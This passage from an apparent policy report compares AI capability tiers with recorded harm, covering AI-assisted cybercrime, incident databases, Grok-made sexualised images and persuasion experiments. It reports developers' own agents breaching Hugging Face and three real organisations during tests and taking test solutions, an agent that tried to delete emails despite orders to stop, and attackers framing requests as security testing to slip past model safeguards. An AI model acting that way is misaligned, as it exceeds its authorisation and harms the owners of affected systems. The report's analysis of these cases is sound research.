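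Forum posts show what criminals try and what they complain about to each other. But people who boast on forums may be less skilled than those who keep quiet, and less of the trade is now public. Public listings for access to hacked networks fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 in early 2026, as police seized forums and sellers moved to private channels. ZeroFox thinks this decline very likely does not reflect less crime.

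The study also ended before Mythos Preview and ARTEX. It mainly found that beginners couldn't turn a model's advice into a working attack, which may not hold for agents that carry out the steps themselves. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. That is a judgement about what the tool makes possible, and a new forum study would be a good way to find out whether beginners are succeeding with it.

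### Breaches by the laboratories' own agents

In two cases in 2026, AI developers' own agents caused the damage, so investigators did not have to infer from an attacker's behaviour whether AI was involved. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models compromised systems that Hugging Face used to run its service and took solutions to their cyber test. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events to find out what had happened, which took hours rather than days with AI's help. The CSIS account does not estimate the financial loss.

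OpenAI had not placed the models in its Critical tier. It had anticipated the ability in its High tier, which covers automated attacks. That tier was much less useful for anticipating the circumstances, because most of the safeguards OpenAI describes for it are meant to stop customers from misusing a released model. The harm was also far below the level the tier exists to prevent.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research would not have predicted this kind of damage. A cyber tier might have shown that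 the models could break in, but not that a test was connected to real targets.

These cases are small compared with ordinary cybercrime, and they provide little evidence of how often criminals use AI. But because such damage can occur without a criminal, a low number of criminal attacks doesn't show that a high-scoring model is safe to test.

### Four explanations for the gap

Cyber scores have risen much faster than recorded losses. There are at least four possible reasons, and each predicts something different.

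| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Attackers adopt new abilities slowly | Damage rises months or years after models gain a skill, even if the models then stop improving |
| Attackers lack something other than skill | Attacks increase, but the money criminals earn does not keep pace |
| Safeguards and patching, prompted by the tiers, work | Attackers avoid restricted models, and they exploit fewer of the flaws that defenders find with AI |
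| Records miss much of the damage | Later counts are much higher, and direct observation reveals more AI use than victims report |

Bottlenecks other than skill best explain the ransomware figures. Claimed attacks rose by half in 2025 while payments barely changed. The average price of basic access to a hacked company network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026. A model that breaks into networks more cheaply adds little for a gang that can already buy access at that price. Gangs lack victims who will pay, much as the gang in the opening example had plenty of stolen passwords but too few accomplices.

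Software flaws are also only one way into a network. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware and found that malicious email and phishing caused half of the incidents. Exploited flaws caused 18%, down 14 percentage points in a year. A model excellent at finding flaws would have no direct effect on the other 82%. This explanation is weaker for spies and saboteurs, who want information or disruption and don't need the victim to pay. Better hacking skills could help them much more than they help a ransomware gang.

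The evidence for slow adoption is mixed. The forum study found plenty of experimenting but few results by the end of 2025, and attackers began using ARTEX widely in the second half of 2026, which is the order we would expect if adoption were slow. Slow adoption would also explain the rise in ransomware claims after April, but nobody has shown that AI caused that rise, and payments for 2026 are not yet known. Bottlenecks will seem the better explanation if payments stay near $820 million despite the extra victims, while a sharp rise would make slow adoption more plausible, though police action and changes in gangs' methods would still be alternative explanations.

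In the ARTEX instances that the FBI analysed, attackers mostly used DeepSeek Flash models, partly because they were cheap and partly because they had no observable safeguards against requests framed as security testing. This suggests that restricting other models deters some attackers from using them but does less to prevent attacks, because those attackers used a different model instead. Since price also influenced their choice, these cases don't show how much of it was due to safeguards.

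Patching has had little visible effect on the figures. Attackers exploited the flaws that defenders found with AI at almost the same rate as other flaws, when the rate should have been lower if defenders' use of AI had protected those flaws. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with Claude, but only 126 had been published as flaws by the time of Garrity's analysis. Most of any benefit may therefore be still to come, or may be missing from the figures because a company can fix a flaw without publishing it. Any benefit is also difficult to attribute to the tiers, since a company might have restricted a strong hacking model or warned software makers about flaws even if it had never published a definition of High or Critical.

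Under-recording explains the small share of losses linked to AI much better than it explains flat ransom payments. Chainalysis's revision for 2024 raised the total by about 10%, which is far too little to hide a doubling or tripling of payments. By contrast, whether a loss is linked to AI usually depends on the victim, who sees only a message or a locked screen. Only sixteen complaints in 2025 linked ransomware to AI, yet the FBI and Amazon found extensive use of AI agents in 2026 when they examined attackers' tools or recorded their activity directly. Part of this difference may be real growth in attackers' use of AI between the two years.

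No single explanation covers every series, and several may hold at once. For ransomware, the most important explanation seems to be that few victims pay. For fraud, victims probably fail to recognise much of the AI involved. There is too little evidence to say how much damage the tiers have prevented.

### Capability, power and the speed of adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a broader reason to expect such a gap. It distinguishes a system's capability from its power to change its environment. A model may be capable of planning an attack, but it gains that power only when someone connects it to a network, gives it money and credentials, and lets it act. Society can therefore limit harm by controlling access and strengthening defences, even as models keep improving.

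They also argue that general-purpose technologies spread only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. The 2025 record fits this argument fairly well. Models became much better at hacking, but the supply of victims, accomplices and buyers did not grow to match.

Past delays may not continue. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators, insurers and staff, while a criminal can download a tool and start the same day. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. Criminals still need time to launder money and find partners they can trust, so losses may not grow as fast as adoption.

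The developers' own agents are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about speed, but they illustrate well the distinction the two draw between a new capability and the power to use it. No criminal had to adopt anything first, so the usual delay between the two had largely disappeared.

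## Harm from systems that no capability tier covers

Capability tiers are of little use when harm depends on who can use a system, how its developer designed the product, or how many people use it. Much of the recorded harm from AI is of this kind, including scams with cloned voices, fake nude images of classmates, and court filings that cite invented cases. None of these requires an exceptionally capable model.

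### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is one of two projects that collect reports of harm from all kinds of AI, and it also covers near misses. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in the case to include it. The database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

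The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of news about AI harm. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, where AI led to actual harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated news. Only a small fraction qualify as incidents or hazards, and the OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

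The AI Incident Database added 148 cases between May and July 2026. Its editor, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped them by theme.

| Type of case | Cases | One reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A daughter's cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call |
| Political influence | 25 | Fake street interviews before an election in Kosovo |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 | Invented references in a South African white paper |
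| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi in the way of an ambulance in Austin |
| Sexual images | 12 | A fake nude image of a classmate in Texas |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | A false announcement of an actor's death |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm or violence | 11 | Sexual and self-harm content shown to an 11-year-old |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | An agent that tried to delete emails despite orders to stop |
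| Policing and other institutional decisions | 8 | A wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | A hiring tool accused of secretly scoring applicants |

Only the 11 cases on agents and cybersecurity, or 7% of the total, are close to a subject that a company tier covers. No group covers biological weapons or runaway AI research. The tiers exist to prevent events that have not yet happened, so the scarcity of matching cases doesn't show that they have the wrong targets. Such events would be missing from the record whether the tiers had prevented them or were never needed.

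Many of the 19 cases of false citations and similar errors happened because a model was unreliable, so a better model might have caused fewer. In a classification that MIT publishes and a language model made, the share of the database's incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents.

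### Why a count is not a rate

Neither database includes a denominator for calculating an incident rate, such as the number of people who use AI or the number of requests they make. If use doubles and incidents rise by 55%, there are fewer incidents per use. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although news coverage is a poor measure of use.

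A survey of business leaders by Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey measured incidents as a share of organisations. The share reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China and covered only incidents that organisations noticed and were willing to report, but its results are more mixed than the steep rise in the database.

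The count also depends on where editors look. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, then searched local coverage for earlier cases. Of the 25 political cases, 14 appear from their titles to concern Kosovo. He warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs in a place or period. The search was still useful, because the database is skewed towards English-language media and would otherwise have missed most of these cases.

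Incidents also differ enormously in size, though each counts once. In one entry, scammers tried to trick a Florida couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy. In another, a Taiwanese romance scam allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people.

The OECD's total of about 17,600 incidents and hazards, as of September 2026, is even harder to interpret because it includes warnings. For example, it counts a speech by China's spy chief about AI threats as a hazard, although no harm had occurred. Two entries dated 12 September also appear to describe the same calls by AI executives to slow development. The databases are good evidence that a type of harm exists and help explain how it happened, but they can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use.

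### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. In a related case from the end of that month, listed in the AI Incident Database, users of the social network X asked Grok to reveal the hidden faces of women and children in photos from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and it reportedly generated images in response. In another case, from April, a man in Pennsylvania allegedly used Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

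xAI's cutoffs, on lying and on forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, did not address this harm. A model could meet both and still undress a stranger in a photograph. Sexualised images can also do lasting damage to thousands of people without coming near xAI's definition of a catastrophe, which requires large-scale death, injury or property damage from a single incident.

A cutoff on image-editing skill would probably not have helped much either. Many tools can make such images, and schoolchildren in several countries have reportedly used AI to make them of their classmates. Grok is built into X, so the editing tool, the victims' photographs and an audience are all in one place. A developer can change the risk considerably without changing the underlying model, by deciding whose photos the tool will edit and who can see the result.

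Stanford HAI reports that in July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic and violent posts shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Grok could have scored the same on a capability test before and after the update.

Researchers can estimate this kind of harm directly if they can sample a platform's public images. Suppose a chatbot posts a million images, and a random sample of 2,000 contains 200 that are sexualised. The estimate is 10%, or 100,000 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87,000 to 113,000. Estimates for rarer content are much less precise. If four of the 2,000 images appear to show children, the estimate is 2,000 such images, but the interval runs from roughly 500 to 5,000. The estimates also depend on how reviewers define "sexualised" and judge age, and the intervals don't reflect this.

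A filter with a low failure rate may still allow a lot of harm on a large platform. If it misses one in 1,000 abusive image requests, then 50,000 such requests produce 50 images, and 50 million produce 50,000. Both cases would have the same result under a limit on the failure rate, like xAI's limit for biology questions.

Laws against such images don't depend on a model's score. Atherton lists two cases under the US Take It Down Act against men accused of publishing deepfake pornography. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down 12 websites with AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 people, according to the OECD. The EU's amended AI Act is due to ban AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. A ban on an output can also cover the small image models that compute cutoffs miss.

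### Persuasion as a dangerous capability

Persuasion is harder to classify, because a fundraiser and a fraudster use much the same skill, and manipulation at a large enough scale could damage a whole country. OpenAI's first safety framework rated models for persuasion, but its current tiers cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Shanghai AI Laboratory does have yellow and red lines for persuasion.

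Current models are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

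| Who did the persuading | Change in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, against 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

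Most of AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

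That result is a problem for capability tiers because the same models were either well ahead of the best debaters or level with them, depending on two settings that a product designer controls. A model tested without the length limit could be placed in a high tier even if the only product that uses it sends short, slow messages.

Persuasion did not depend on accuracy either. The total number of claims predicted each group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up. A benchmark of factual accuracy would therefore be a poor substitute for a test of persuasion.

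### From persuasive conversations to elections

The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the change AI had produced was still detectable but had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the change people had produced was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new decision to give.

The experiments didn't measure how anyone voted, and their conditions favoured persuasion. Participants were paid to hold political conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see political content usually varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so audience size can matter more than how persuasive the content is.

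Suppose one campaign reaches two million people with a model that shifts opinion by five points, and another reaches 100,000 people with a model that shifts it by 14 points. The first produces a total shift of 10 million points and the second 1.4 million. A persuasion cutoff at ten points would cover only the second campaign's model.

The incident records show that people use AI to deceive voters in real elections, but not how many voters believed the material or changed their minds. The Kosovo cases include fake television news and invented scenes with candidates, and in Bosnia and Herzegovina 14 parties accused a rival of spreading deepfakes of the candidate they supported. Most of the records concern fake videos and images, which the conversation experiments did not test.

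Controls on reach seem more promising than a persuasion score, at least for elections. A developer could restrict automated political messaging or limit how many people one customer's chatbot can contact. Labeling messages as AI-generated may help less, because studies so far have not found that it makes them less persuasive.

### Rare catastrophes and common harm

Supporters of the present tiers can reply that the tiers were meant only for the most severe harms. Laws on fraud, harassment, product safety and professional conduct already apply to smaller harms. Courts have, for example, sanctioned lawyers for invented citations without asking which model wrote them.

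This division of labour makes sense because common harms produce evidence quickly. If a filter fails, victims and journalists may notice within days, and the developer can fix it. But society can't wait for cases to learn about the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, so it needs tests and precautions beforehand.

Cohere cites low birth weight as a threshold that works because its relationship to harm is direct and well evidenced. By comparing products' features and failure rates with the number of people harmed, regulators could collect similar evidence for common AI harms, but not for catastrophes that have never occurred.

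The defence is weaker where other laws act too late or don't cover the harm. By the time a court punishes the person who made an image, the image has already spread. MIT's classification puts 5% of recorded incidents in the EU AI Act's prohibited category and 26% in its high-risk category, whose rules the July amendments delayed. The remaining two-thirds or so fall into categories with lighter duties or none, although ordinary criminal and civil law may still cover them.

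Capability tiers are poorly suited to some kinds of harm, such as harm from chatbots that people treat as friends. One study analysed more than 35,000 excerpts of conversations with Replika, a companion app, and found harms that included verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Stanford HAI notes that most AI safety frameworks do not cover harm that grows out of an ongoing relationship. The AI Incident Database includes several suicides and killings in which people allege that a chatbot played a part, though the allegations don't establish that it did.

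Definitions of catastrophe that count only harm from a single incident exclude harm spread across many incidents, however large the total. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one death a year for every ten million users. With a billion users, that is 100 deaths a year, twice the threshold of 50 in the California definition that xAI adopted. The definition still wouldn't cover them, because each death is a separate incident.

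The main objection to the division of labour is that harms outside the tiers get less attention and testing. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) observe in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that company thresholds mostly concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Their research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes thresholds for eight risks, including persuasion, discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption. Cohere similarly complains that present harms are neglected, though as a developer it has an interest in lighter rules.

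Stanford HAI's findings give some support to the idea that tiers divert attention from harms they don't cover. Almost all leading developers publish results on general capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, manipulation or security. Of the seven models Stanford HAI compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these. But the list also includes Cybench and a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, both subjects that the tiers cover, so diverted attention can't fully explain the gaps. Companies may also run tests that they don't publish.

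Newman and colleagues acknowledge that bias and discrimination persist even though people have discussed and recorded them for years, so attention alone may not be enough to stop them. Tiers for these harms would encourage more testing before release, but the tests would still be little help in predicting harm from a feature that a company adds later or a product that suddenly gains millions of users.

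Developers could address this gap by reporting how often each product causes a given harm and how many people use it. A regulator could then require changes to a feature when the estimated number of victims is too high, whatever tier the model is in. Developers would have to give outsiders enough data to check the figures, since otherwise a developer that looks less carefully for harm would appear safer.
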